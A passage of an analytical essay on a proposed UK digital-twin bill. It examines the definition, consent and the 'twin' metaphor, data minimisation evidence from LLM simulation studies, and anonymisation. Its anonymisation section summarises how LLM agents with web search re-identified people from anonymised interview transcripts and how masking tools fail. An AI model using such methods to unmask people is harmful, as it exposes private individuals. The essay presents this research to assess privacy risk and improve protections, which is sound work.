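| Research simulation | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Deepfake video | Covered | Unclear | Probably not covered |

A film recommender holds a representation of a customer's preferences, so it meets half of the definition. But it estimates what the customer will click, which hardly counts as simulating cognitive performance. If Onwurah succeeds in including it, every shop and streaming service will have to ask for express permission, and most people will see the law as another box to tick before watching a film.

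A chatbot with memory might note that its user is vegetarian, has a daughter and likes blunt answers. If it uses these notes only to plan her meals, it isn't simulating her. The same notes become a rough personal value model if she asks which of two jobs would make her happier, or if the company asks which advertisement would persuade her. Whether a law based on the definition applies would therefore depend on how the company uses the notes, which an outsider can't easily check. The notes may also describe her mother, who has never used the chatbot. Under the press release's wording, the company might need the mother's consent too.

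The Stanford research simulation is the clearest case, because the team built its models to reproduce particular people's answers, values and personality. The models would be lawful if the participants' consent counted as explicit and specific enough to cover later studies by other academics. The case is harder for people who joined a survey panel before such models existed, like some of the Germans whom Kinzinger and Hartmann modelled. Researchers would probably want the exemption for them.

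So the definition fits a university study with willing participants better than it fits the commercial profiling that prompted the bill. A narrower test would help, such as Bonagiri and colleagues' test of whether somebody acts on a system's claims about a person's mind. Under that test, the law would cover the advertising use of the chatbot's notes but not the meal planning.

Deepfakes have the opposite problem, because the long title on the UK Parliament page mentions neither faces nor voices, although the proposal is meant to cover both. A bill's contents have to fall within its long title. The title ends with "and for connected purposes", but a video that puts someone's face on another body needn't model their preferences, so it may not count as connected. Likeness probably belongs in a separate law, which could follow the foreign examples. The long title also refers to regulation and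 to individuals' rights over their data, and doesn't mention a ban, so Parliament could use the same bill to enact something close to the rights view.

### What the word "twin" does to consent

Onwurah sums up her principle as "there is only one you", which suggests that the harm lies in making a second one. In *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) argue that current systems fall far short of being a second person and that calling them twins misleads people.

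Engineers use "digital twin" for a virtual model of a physical system that sensors keep up to date. A car dashboard qualifies by that standard, and a detailed but static 3D drawing doesn't. Engineers can measure how closely the model matches the machine, and nobody confuses a model of a turbine with the turbine. Annoni and colleagues think companies that sell twins of people borrow the credibility of the engineering term without meeting its standards. They distinguish three things that "twin" could mean for a person:

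- The system's answers are so similar to the person's that people who know them can't reliably tell the difference.
- The system also has the memories and information that make up the person's life, and acts as one consistent character at work, at home and among friends.
- The system also has conscious experiences like the person's.

Annoni and colleagues conclude that current systems fail on all three. Personal data has gaps, which a language model fills with generic guesses. Even a complete archive of messages would omit gestures and unspoken thoughts. A model can also be right for the wrong reason. It might predict that the philosopher Derek Parfit enjoyed photography by relying on what similar people enjoy, without drawing on his trips to photograph Venice. They also think language models are almost certainly not conscious.

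Their case on the first meaning is the weakest, because it relies on a test of the Daniel Dennett model, built on GPT-3, a language model several generations behind today's. They also object that a trained model stays fixed while the person changes, but a builder who keeps the person's data in a transcript or skill file can add yesterday's messages to it. The other two objections are stronger, because more fluent answers wouldn't supply the missing parts of a life or show that the system had experiences.

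The word "twin" affects consent because people can't give informed agreement to something they misunderstand. Annoni and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who credit an AI system with human qualities trust it too much and tell it more than they should. Someone invited to create a "twin" may assume that it will share her loyalties and keep her secrets, and so let it negotiate her salary. But she has authorised an estimate based on her messages, from a system that will often answer even on subjects she has never written about. If the consent form explained this, she might refuse, or limit the model to subjects her messages cover well.

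A more modest name could instead lead people to underestimate the model. Annoni and colleagues consider "role-playing system" and "linguistic pattern engine" as replacements, without settling on either. Someone who gives her life story to a "linguistic pattern engine" probably doesn't expect it to predict her survey answers 85% as accurately as she would repeat them two weeks later, as the Stanford models did in 2024. She might then agree too readily because the name sounds harmless.

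Giving people plain facts about a model would do more for consent than finding a better noun for it. They need to know what data goes in, what questions the model will answer, how often it is wrong and who will see the answers. The Stanford consent process was fairly sober. Park and colleagues told participants that the models "aim to simulate how [they] might behave in specific situations". The university's publicity was less careful. An article from Stanford HAI opens with the claim that a personality can be "captured and brought to life inside an artificial mind".

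Onwurah's bill could keep "digital twin" as a defined legal term and still require companies to describe the system plainly when they ask for consent. Her argument doesn't depend on the metaphor, because a company can use even a profile too crude and inaccurate to be called a twin to decide which prices, news and job adverts a person sees.

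## How much personal data an accurate model needs

Builders collect life stories because they expect the stories to improve predictions. European law limits an organisation to the personal data it needs for its stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation. A builder who asks for two hours of someone's memories should therefore be able to say how much the memories improve accuracy and why the model's purpose requires that improvement.

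### What each kind of data added

Park and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They gave one language model different information about the same 1,052 Americans and compared the results. Their main test was the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American questionnaire on subjects such as religion, race and government spending. They dropped 27 questions that closely matched something in the interview, which left 150. A prediction counted as correct only if it was the same as the participant's answer.

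Participants took the survey again two weeks later and repeated 79.5% of their answers. People change their minds, misread questions and answer carelessly, so this test-retest agreement is a sensible ceiling for a model. Normalised accuracy is the model's accuracy divided by that figure. For a model built from both the interview and the survey answers, it comes to

$$\frac{72.8}{79.5} \approx 0.92$$

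A normalised accuracy of 92% overstates how well the model knows the person. Giving every participant the same answers, the most common in the sample for each question, would be right 59.3% of the time, or about 75% after the same division. The last column of the table uses that guess as its starting point and gives the share of the remaining 20.2 points that each model gains.

| What the prediction uses | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
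|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Interview and survey, fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |

Knowing someone's age, gender, race, ideology and party hardly helped. A short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves did no better, at 59.7%. The interview and the survey were equally useful alone, and combining them gained more than three points over either, because each contains information the other misses. Interviews gave better predictions about work, religion, class and well-being, while survey answers were better for predicting attitudes.

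The survey result depends on how closely the known answers relate to the missing one. For example, when the model predicted a person's view on sex before marriage, it already had that person's view on sex between people aged 14 to 16. A builder with answers on less closely related subjects should expect a lower score.

Before fine-tuning, the model scored 69.0% with the same interview and survey in the prompt. Training it on other participants' answers to the same questions added about six points. An older statistical method that uses decision trees instead of a language model reached 72.6% from demographics and survey answers after similar training. A builder who already has many people's answers to a question may therefore be able to predict one more person's answer without their life story. This doesn't work for questions that nobody has answered yet, which are the ones researchers most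 want simulations for.

### Personality and money

Park and colleagues also predicted scores on five personality traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism. With demographics alone, the average error was 0.65 on a five-point scale, the same as predicting the sample average for everybody. The correlation between predicted and real scores was still high, at 0.73, because it compares the five traits within each person, and most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism. Personal data did help here. With interview and survey answers, the error fell to 0.47, compared with 0.30 when participants retook the test themselves.

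Interview and survey data did not improve on demographics for predicting choices in economic games, such as how much of $5 to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.28 with the interview and 0.29 with the interview and survey together. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People were fairly consistent when they played the games again, with a retest error of 0.21, so the models did not capture stable differences between them. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.24, but only by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

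Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how people act on them when money or reputation is at stake. If so, a model built from a two-hour interview about fairness could accurately predict what the person says about fairness but poorly predict how they act. A company that wants to predict spending would then gain little from asking people for their life stories.

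### How much of the interview a model needs

In the 2024 version of the study, the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each interview and reran the test. Normalised accuracy was 0.79, compared with 0.85 for the full interview and 0.71 for demographics. The remaining fifth of the transcript, roughly 1,300 words, kept more than half of the full interview's advantage over demographics.

The current version repeats the test with a newer language model and finds a smaller loss of accuracy. Accuracy was 67.1% with a fifth of the interview and 69.4% with all of it. Adding 24 minutes' worth of talk to demographic data therefore raised accuracy by 6.7 points, and adding the other 96 minutes raised it by another 2.3.

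These results are less certain than the main ones because, according to the study's appendix, the exploratory tests, including the cuts to the interview, used a random 100 of the participants. Accuracy varies between participants by about seven points (one standard deviation, calculated from the study's variance test), so an average over 100 people could be off by about 1.3 points either way. That is precise enough to show that a fifth of an interview gives much better accuracy than demographics, but the loss of accuracy from the cut could be noticeably larger or smaller than 2.3 points.

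The tests are stronger evidence that researchers can keep less data than that they can ask for less. A random fifth of a two-hour transcript includes parts of the whole conversation, which ranged from childhood to politics. A 24-minute interview would have to omit or rush through most of those subjects. It might still work well if somebody designed it for the purpose, but the deletion test can't show that. A shorter transcript also doesn't necessarily expose less, since the remaining fifth may mention the participant's illness or divorce.

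Summarising transcripts is another way to keep less personal data. When Park and colleagues replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Accuracy evidently depends more on the facts than on the person's way of speaking, so a builder could delete the recording and the transcript once the summary exists. The summary would still contain the intimate facts, and whether anyone could identify the person from them is a separate problem.

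Summaries lost more in the German study by Kinzinger and Hartmann, where raw survey answers beat written portraits by 0.8, 6.2 and 7.2 percentage points, depending on the language model. One portrait replaced a woman's rating for getting annoyed at interruptions, the lowest of six possible, with a flat statement that she does not get annoyed. A summary that kept the ratings would presumably lose less.

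### High scores from models that barely tell people apart

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built models of 2,058 Americans who had each spent about 2.4 hours answering 500 questions. The researchers tested the models on 88 questions left out of the prompt, which came from a shopping task and classic experiments on judgement. The models scored 71.7%, compared with 81.7% for participants who answered the same questions again, so their normalised accuracy was about 88% (71.7 divided by 81.7).

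The scoring is more generous than in the Stanford study, although the results look similar. On questions with a scale, a close prediction gets most of the credit. Predicting 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scores 83%. Random guessing scored 59.2% overall. On some questions, the models' answers also differed widely from people's. About 45% of participants refused a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10% risk, compared with 4% of their models.

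Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a tougher test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods and sharing news articles, and compared the 1,784 who took part with their models on 164 outcomes. Accuracy was 74.8% with the full set of personal answers, 74.6% with 14 demographic facts, and 73.4% with no information about the person. Nearly 500 further answers, including tests for anxiety and depression, therefore added 0.2 points to the demographics, a difference small enough to be chance.

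Accuracy scores can miss some of what a model has learned, so Peng and colleagues also measured whether the models put people in the right order. For each question, they calculated the correlation between people's answers and their models' answers, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship. The average was 0.20 with full data, 0.15 with demographics and 0.08 with no personal information. The extra answers helped, but a correlation of 0.20 is still weak, about the same as that between height and intelligence.

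Peng and colleagues give an example of how a model can get better at ranking people without predicting their answers more accurately. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only demographics predicts 3 for both and is wrong by one point each time. A model given full data predicts 3 and 5, which is also wrong by one point each time, but it correctly ranks the second person as feeling less in control. A company choosing whom to target might find that ranking useful, but it would be a poor basis for speaking on either person's behalf.

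Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain why such models can still score well. They split each answer into four parts:

$$\text{answer} = \text{item mean} + \text{person signal} + \text{person-by-item signal} + \text{noise}$$

The item mean is the average answer to a question. The person signal is someone's general tendency, such as giving high ratings to almost everything. The person-by-item signal is what they think about a particular question beyond that tendency. For example, someone who supports most public spending but objects to the space programme has a strong person-by-item signal on space. Noise is the part of an answer that changes when the person answers the same question again.

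Ahn and colleagues used questions that people in the Toubia study had answered twice to estimate how much of the variation in answers was noise. After removing the item means, they attributed 54.8% of the remaining variation to the person-by-item signal, 6.4% to the person signal and 38.8% to noise. The models recovered about a tenth of the person-by-item signal. A participant's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of it, so people's unpredictability isn't the main reason the models did poorly.

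Most of the models' accuracy came from the item mean, which is the average of other people's answers to a question. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting that average was more accurate than using the personalised model, by 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points. On the Toubia data, the average scored 75.6% and the model 72.7%. A builder could get the higher score without any data about the person, provided enough other people had answered the same question.

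The personal records contained more information than the language models used. Ahn and colleagues fitted a standard regression to the same records, and it explained 15.4% of the variation around the average in the Toubia data, compared with 5.3% for the language model. The regression had an advantage because it also learned from other participants' answers to each test question, which the language model was not given. Still, collecting more personal data looks like the wrong first step when a simple method can explain almost three times as much variation with the data already collected.

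### Why the studies disagree

The current Stanford models beat guessing the most common answer by 13.5 points on the GSS, so Ahn and colleagues' verdict does not apply to them. Park and colleagues also checked whether their models resembled the person or just a generic respondent. Models built from demographics agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the real person only 61% of the time. Those built from interview and survey data agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time.

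Kinzinger and Hartmann also found clear gains from personal data. They tested their 500 German models on 183 questions and got correlations across people of up to 0.59, three times the average that Peng and colleagues found. The table uses one of their setups, in which the model Qwen 3 received the raw answers and did no extra reasoning. The studies score answers differently, so scores are comparable only within a row.

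| Study | No personal data | Demographics | Full data | Gain over demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, GSS | 59.3% | 60.4% | 72.8% | 12.4 points |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann | 65–66% | 70.6% | 76.2% | 5.6 points |
| Peng and colleagues | 73.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% | 0.2 points |

The most likely explanation is how closely the personal data relates to the test questions. Participants in the Stanford interviews directly stated the answer to about one GSS question in ten, and what they said gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Peng and colleagues instead asked about new situations, such as whether a participant would share a particular article, and a personality test is less relevant to those.

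The German panel also fits this explanation. About two thirds of its test questions concerned work, income, housing or migration, and under 4% concerned attitudes, values or personality. Someone's job and rent help a model predict their income. The study shows that existing records can predict many facts about a person's life, but it is weaker evidence that they can predict values.

Ahn and colleagues found the same pattern within a single dataset. On ten questions about government policy, the language model's predictions of individual people's views accounted for 13.4% of the variation around the average. On 29 other questions, they accounted for 0.4%, although people's views on those questions were about as stable. Some of the personal data, such as party and ideology, relates directly to policy.

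Newer language models may explain part of the difference. Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, while Peng and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-4.1, which is several generations old, and one of the datasets in Ahn and colleagues' analysis uses predictions from GPT-3. But Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with no better results. And the interviews didn't improve Opus 5.5's predictions of the economic games, so a better model doesn't remove the need for relevant data.

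### What a builder could do without

How much data a model needs depends on its purpose. Many users only want to know what a population thinks on average, and detailed models of individuals are hard to justify for that. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the models' average answer was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the human average, which they calculate is roughly as good as asking ten people. A company with one question could ask ten customers instead of holding 500 answers from each of 1,784 people. The Stanford models do better, with an error of 0.16 standard deviations. By the same rough arithmetic, that is about as good as asking 40 people, which is still cheap.

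Models become more attractive when a researcher has hundreds of questions, because the same models can answer all of them. They could also cause more harm, because any systematic error would affect every result. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, finds that surveys of digital twins estimate the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that synthetic respondents exaggerate differences between groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

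A builder who wants to learn what one person thinks should ask that person whenever possible. One direct question takes less data than a life story, and even an old answer to it recovered almost six times as much of a person's particular view as the models did. When nobody can ask, or the person would have to answer far too many questions, the builder should collect information close to the decisions the model will face. A clinic that wants to predict treatment choices needs to know how patients feel about pain, risk and dependence, but probably doesn't need to know about their first job.

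Data minimisation is harder for builders of general-purpose models to follow, because almost anything about a person might be relevant to some future question. Using the same interviews for many studies spreads their cost, but it also makes the purpose more open-ended, so the law's test of necessity excludes less data. A research bank could reduce this problem by naming the subjects it will cover and refusing questions outside them.

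Collecting too little data is also risky, because models built from demographics alone predict some groups less accurately than others. On the GSS, the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted political groups was 7.9 points with demographics and 4.5 with survey answers. With the interview alone it was 6.9, not reliably smaller than with demographics, although interviews had seemed to narrow the gap in 2024. The interview widened the gap between racial groups by 1.8 points. So fairness is a good reason to collect some survey answers, but only weakly supports collecting a life story.

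In the German study, adding all 728 further questions to demographics raised accuracy by 5.2 points on average, but the last quarter of those questions added only about one point and almost nothing to the correlation. Kinzinger and Hartmann ranked the questions by how widely people's answers varied, but a random order worked just as well. They did not test choosing questions by relevance to the prediction, which is the choice that matters most for data minimisation.

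Measuring how much accuracy each kind of data adds would settle the question. Researchers would take one group of people and one set of test questions suited to a stated purpose. They would add data such as work history, health, family and political opinions one kind at a time, and compare each result with guessing the most common answer and with the participants' own answers on a retest. They would also need to vary the order, because different kinds of data overlap. The Stanford interview, for example, adds 9.0 points to a model that already has demographics but only 3.5 to one that has survey answers. Scores should include the correlation across people, or a model that has learned only the averages will look successful.

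Park and colleagues already have most of what they need to measure how much each interview topic adds to their models' accuracy. Their interview follows a script, so they could remove one topic at a time, where they earlier removed text at random. The script asks about arrests, for example, including those of friends and relatives. If removing every answer about arrests lowers accuracy by a tenth of a point, a builder has no good reason to ask about them. If it lowers accuracy by five points, the builder should tell participants so before they decide whether to answer.

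## Whether the source material can be made anonymous

Most of the disputes so far would matter less if nobody could tell whose life story a builder had. Builders usually try to ensure this by removing names. Park and colleagues describe their interviews as "difficult to anonymize" even with pseudonyms, and they spent more than six months working out the consent procedure with their ethics board. Experiments published in 2026 support their caution by showing that language models can now identify some people from the text left after names are removed.

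### How ordinary details single a person out

In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney reported that ZIP code, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of Americans. None of these facts is secret, and a rough calculation shows why they are enough. A ZIP code has about 10,000 residents on average. With 365 birthdays, 80 birth years and two genders, there are 58,400 possible combinations. If residents fell evenly across them, the chance that nobody else in the ZIP code shared a given resident's combination would be

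$$\left(1-\frac{1}{58{,}400}\right)^{9{,}999} \approx 0.84$$

which is close to Sweeney's figure.

The same thing happens in ordinary prose. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026), a paper on measuring this risk, gives the example of a text that gives no name but contains "37-year-old", "female", "nephrologist" and "Brisbane". Brisbane has over two million people but probably only a few dozen kidney specialists, and very few of them can be women aged 37.

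Unique details identify a person only if somebody can find the same details next to a name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov needed only a handful of film preferences per person to link anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. This was possible because some Netflix customers had rated the same films on IMDb.

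Survey answers can be just as distinctive. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) counted how many respondents were unique in a public Pew Research Center data file. Region, sex, age group and education singled out 0.1% of them. Eight answers to questions about the economy and inequality singled out 18%, and adding the four demographic facts raised that to 90%. A model built from 500 answers therefore almost certainly rests on a unique record. To identify the person, though, an outsider would need to know some of those answers already, as a spouse might, or find them in something the person had posted.

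### Putting names to interviews

Identifying the author of an anonymous text used to take a skilled investigator hours, and most people were safe because nobody would go to the trouble. A language model with web search can now attempt it in minutes. Three studies have tested this on the Anthropic Interviewer dataset, which the AI company Anthropic published in December 2025. In its 1,250 conversations, an AI interviewer asked 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 creative professionals how they use AI at work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details, but it called this "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard", because participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts.

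*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the transcripts of the 125 scientists, 24 of whom mentioned at least one publication. Li's software searched for those publications, and Li checked the most confident matches by hand and accepted six. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. All six transcripts were linked to a publication, but the number of scientists identified with certainty is smaller. Some of the six had described a thesis, which has one author, whereas a match to a paper with five authors would leave five candidates.

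The interview format contributed to the problem. Several scientists revealed little at first, but the AI interviewer's follow-up questions drew out the details that identified them. The Stanford interviewer also asks follow-ups. In Park and colleagues' example, if a participant grew up in New Hampshire and liked nature, the interviewer would ask about particular trails. The answers to such questions make an interview more informative but also easier to trace to the participant.

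Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 scientists from the same dataset who had talked about their past research. Their software produced names for 11. The researchers rejected two because those people's careers contradicted the transcripts, and judged the other nine correct. They couldn't confirm the nine because nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the interviewees.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, went through all 1,250 transcripts. A first pass gave 124 confident answers, but in 60 of them the software had only found the dataset online, and in three it had found a business. Wen and Li then repeated the searches and kept only the 43 cases where the same person came up repeatedly. Repeating the searches removes random guesses, but a search that leads to the wrong person once may do so every time. The count could also be too low, because they used a small, cheap model for most of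 this work.

To measure how well software identifies people, researchers need people whose identities they already know. Lermen and colleagues found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and account handles, then had the software try to identify each user. It named 226 users (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for most of the rest. Of the names it gave, 90% were right.

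Wen and Li selected 822 people from a Reddit forum where people introduce themselves and invite questions. A language model read public web pages about each person and wrote a fictional interview about AI at work, leaving out names. Human judges did no better than chance at telling these interviews from real ones. Wen and Li then tested whether 15 model setups could identify the people from the interviews, and the five strongest named 47.0% to 48.3% of them. For the six strongest setups with web search, 89% to 97% of the names marked as high-confidence were correct, so a user would know which names to believe.

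| People tested | Matched | Share | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists who mentioned a publication (Li) | 6 of 24 | 25% | By hand |
| All scientists (Li) | 6 of 125 | 4.8% | By hand |
| Scientists who described past research (Lermen and colleagues) | 9 of 33 | 27% | By hand |
| All scientists (Lermen and colleagues) | 9 of 125 | 7.2% | By hand |
| All interviewees (Wen and Li) | 43 of 1,250 | 3.4% | Repeated searches |
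| Synthetic interviewees (Wen and Li) | About 390 of 822 | 47–48% | Known identities |
| Hacker News users (Lermen and colleagues) | 226 of 338 | 67% | Known identities |

### Which rate applies to an ordinary respondent

Part of the spread comes from using different denominators. Li's six matches are 25% of the scientists who mentioned a publication and under 5% of all the scientists. The 25% figure describes people who talked about work that anyone can look up, and most survey participants have no such work.

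Most of the remaining difference comes from how much about each person is already online. Averaged across Wen and Li's setups, confident answers correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. A professor's university, subject and publications are online and together usually fit one person, whereas an actor shares each film credit with a large cast. The 822 people tested were also unusually public. Journalists, filmmakers, company founders, professors and actors made up 57% of them, and three of the models could name between 15% and 28% of the group without searching, because they had learned enough about these people in training.

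The synthetic interviews were also easier to trace because a model had written them from public web pages, so many of their details could be matched online. Real interviewees mention many things that nobody has published. Wen and Li warn against reading their results as estimates for the population. Lermen and colleagues give a similar warning about their Hacker News users, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles and so weren't trying to hide who they were.

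The 3.4% rate is the best starting point for an ordinary respondent, since most of those 1,250 people were ordinary workers. Three of the 43 matches were creative professionals, and the other 40 were scientists and general workers. Scientists were matched at a higher rate than general workers, so at most 35 of the 1,000 workers were matched, or 3.5%. In a bank of 1,052 people, a rate of 3.4% would expose about 36.

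A life story could be easier to trace to a person than a conversation about AI at work, because it is longer and gives more details to match. Interviewees said roughly 6,500 words each in the Stanford study, compared with about 800 in Wen and Li's synthetic interviews, which follow the pattern of the real interviews about AI at work. Lermen and colleagues tried to link film fans' comments across Reddit forums. At a setting where 90% of the links were right, they found 3.1% of the people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. But a life story could also be harder to trace, because much of what people say about a childhood illness or a divorce is nowhere on the web. No published study seems to have tried to identify people from life-story interviews, so it isn't clear which effect is larger.

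All of these experiments also model the attacker as a stranger with a search engine. An ex-husband, a former boss or a neighbour knows things that aren't online and may recognise a story after two paragraphs. For someone with little public presence, acquaintances are probably the bigger danger, and search experiments don't measure it.

The share of interviewees who can be identified is likely to rise. Li rejected a seventh match because the relevant paper had apparently not come out yet, and expects that its publication could expose the interviewee. Models are also getting better at identifying people. On a sample of 143 synthetic interviews, a small model from April 2025 named 42% of the people, while a model from July 2026 named 95%. Anyone who has already downloaded a transcript can run future models on it.

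### What removing names leaves behind

The standard defence is a program that finds and masks names, places, organisations and dates. Wen and Li tested Microsoft's widely used Presidio on those 143 interviews. In each one, at least one of 12 model setups had already named the person, so the test measures how well masking protects people who are known to be at risk. After masking, at least one setup could still name the person in 122 of the interviews (85.3%). The average success rate across setups fell from 75.1% to 62.0%.

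Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters. The words that identify people are mostly ordinary ones, such as a job description next to a project and the number of years it took, and a program that looks for names won't change them.

*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a broader test of 12 anonymisation tools, found the same weakness. It used census data to create synthetic texts about realistic Americans. It counted a person as re-identified if a model could recover a direct identifier, such as an address, from the cleaned text, or enough other facts to leave fewer than five possible people in the country. The risk of re-identification after cleaning was 44% when the text stated details in a standard form and 69% when it stated them in an unusual one. When the text only implied a detail, most tools failed to reduce the risk. This is a problem for life stories, in which people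 imply a great deal. For example, a man who never names his town may still reveal it by mentioning the ferry he took to school and the year the cannery closed.

Wen and Li also tried replacing true details with plausible false ones. This lowered the average success rate to 34.2%, the best result of any change to the text, and every setup failed on 44 of the 143 interviews. Some models identified the contradictions but attributed them to transcription errors. The success rate fell further, to 21.6%, when Wen and Li left the text unchanged and instructed the models to respect privacy. But such an instruction can't protect published data, because whoever runs the search chooses the model's instructions. AI companies can build refusals into their own services, but several of the strongest models in the test were open-weight, so people can run them without the company's involvement.

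### Rewriting the passages that identify someone

A more careful approach is to find the details that could identify the person and make those vaguer. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, built a system called AURA that does this. It finds the passages in a transcript that could lead a searcher to the speaker, masks them, and uses a language model to fill the gaps with more general wording. AURA produces several versions and picks the one that reveals least, breaking ties in favour of the version that keeps the most content. In one of the paper's invented examples, a woman who runs a small prepared-food business and teaches at a neighbourhood kitchen store becomes a caterer who teaches cooking sessions.

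Li and colleagues tested AURA on 53 real transcripts from the Anthropic dataset. An earlier attack had linked each transcript to one person or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. Three models then tried to identify the speakers from the rewritten text. The ranges in the table run from the least to the most successful of these models, and the AURA row also covers three versions of the system.

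| Treatment | Re-identified, of 53 | Background facts kept | Views and habits kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking names (Presidio) | 26–40 | 98% | 98% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 98% | 97% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11–18 | 89% | 98% |
| Earlier AI anonymiser | 10–12 | 67% | 96% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 70–75% | 96–98% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0% | 0% |

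The last row is a form of differential privacy, a mathematical method that adds enough random change to guarantee a limit on what anyone can learn. At the strictest setting, the resulting text was unusable. Looser settings kept more of the content, but AURA kept even more, usually with fewer people identified.

Li and colleagues report that AURA kept 72–76% of the content. To get this figure, they paired every background fact in a transcript, such as the speaker's profession, with every fact about the speaker's views or habits, and counted a pair as kept only if both facts survived. AURA removed over a quarter of the background facts but almost none of the facts about views or habits, and the combined figure doesn't show this difference.

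These are the best results so far for readable text, but 53 transcripts is a small test. Where a model identified nobody, the true identification rate could still be as high as 6.7%, and where a model identified seven of the 53, it could be as high as 25%. AURA offers no guarantee against a stronger model. Its first stage also uses web search, so a builder who wants to protect an interview must first send details from it to a search company. Human raters found false information in 13% of the rewritten passages they judged. In one, a doctoral student near the end of her research had become someone who recently finished a project.

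There is less evidence on more intimate texts. *Anonpsy* (2026) describes a system for rewriting psychiatric case histories, which resemble life stories more than conversations about office software do. On a scale from 1 to 5, psychiatrists rated the re-identification risk of its rewrites at 1.5 on average, against 2.8 for those of an ordinary language model. That suggests the rewrites look safer to specialists, but their impressions can't show what a search would find. The study of the 53 transcripts shows how much identifying information can remain in text after every name is removed.

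### Whether the safer text still predicts the person

AURA's pattern of losses looks encouraging for a personal value model, which needs people's views more than their addresses. But the views it preserved were about AI, such as when to trust it and which tasks to hand over. Li and colleagues checked whether a reader could still find those views in the text, but didn't test whether a model could use the text to predict the speaker's views on other subjects.

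No published study appears to measure both re-identification and predictive accuracy on the same interviews. The Stanford models lost little accuracy with summaries or shortened transcripts, and Toubia and colleagues got similar accuracy from over a dozen ways of preparing a person's data, including summaries. But a summary can still include a person's home town, employer or rare illness, so these results don't show how removing identifying facts would affect accuracy.

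Wang and colleagues come closest to testing this, though with survey answers. They gave eleven open-weight models eight of a person's answers and had them predict others, with and without that person's 15-item demographic record. In the Pew survey, 95% of respondents had a demographic record that no one else in the file shared. Adding the record reduced the typical model's prediction error by only 3% on the Pew survey and 1% on a second survey about national identity. The reduction was about twice as large for two commercial models. Still, a builder could leave out the demographic record, the most identifying part of the data, and lose little accuracy about individuals.

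The record mattered more for comparing groups. With it, the typical model reproduced 42% of the real differences between groups in the Pew survey, and 23% without it. A researcher who wants to know how Catholics and atheists differ on pensions would therefore lose some accuracy by withholding religion, though the models reproduced religious differences poorly even with that information.

False details reduced accuracy more than missing ones. When Wang and colleagues gave the eleven models ten demographic facts about another respondent chosen at random, eight predicted individual answers less accurately than they had with no demographic facts. Replacing true details with false ones protected people better than masking did, but this result counts against using it, because the resulting model may represent somebody who doesn't exist.

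Losing background facts may also harm interviews more than survey records, because a model reasons from the circumstances people describe. If the rewrite turns a full-time student into a person who finished a project, the model can no longer infer that she probably has no supervisor at work. AURA lost more facts about occupation than about any other part of people's backgrounds.

An accurate model of a person needs information that sets them apart, so it can't be built from perfectly anonymous material. In practice this is less of a problem than it sounds, because a distinctive fact identifies someone only if another person can connect it to a name. A woman's exact job is probably on her employer's website, but her views on inheritance tax probably aren't online unless she argues about them under her own name. So a builder may be able to remove most of the facts that others could look up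 and keep most of the opinions. This will work worst for people whose lives and opinions are already public.

### An experiment on both at once

Researchers can't answer the question with the Anthropic transcripts, because the interviewees didn't complete a survey whose answers a model could try to predict. Wen and Li's synthetic interviewees don't help either, since a language model invented their answers. The Stanford data is much better suited, because it combines life stories with survey answers that researchers can hold back from the model.

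Researchers could prepare four versions of each interview: the pseudonymised original, one with all names and places masked, one rewritten with AURA's method, and a summary of that rewrite. They would build a model from each version and compare the models' accuracy on the same survey questions. With all 1,052 participants, the average would be precise to within half a point, so a loss of one point would be clear.

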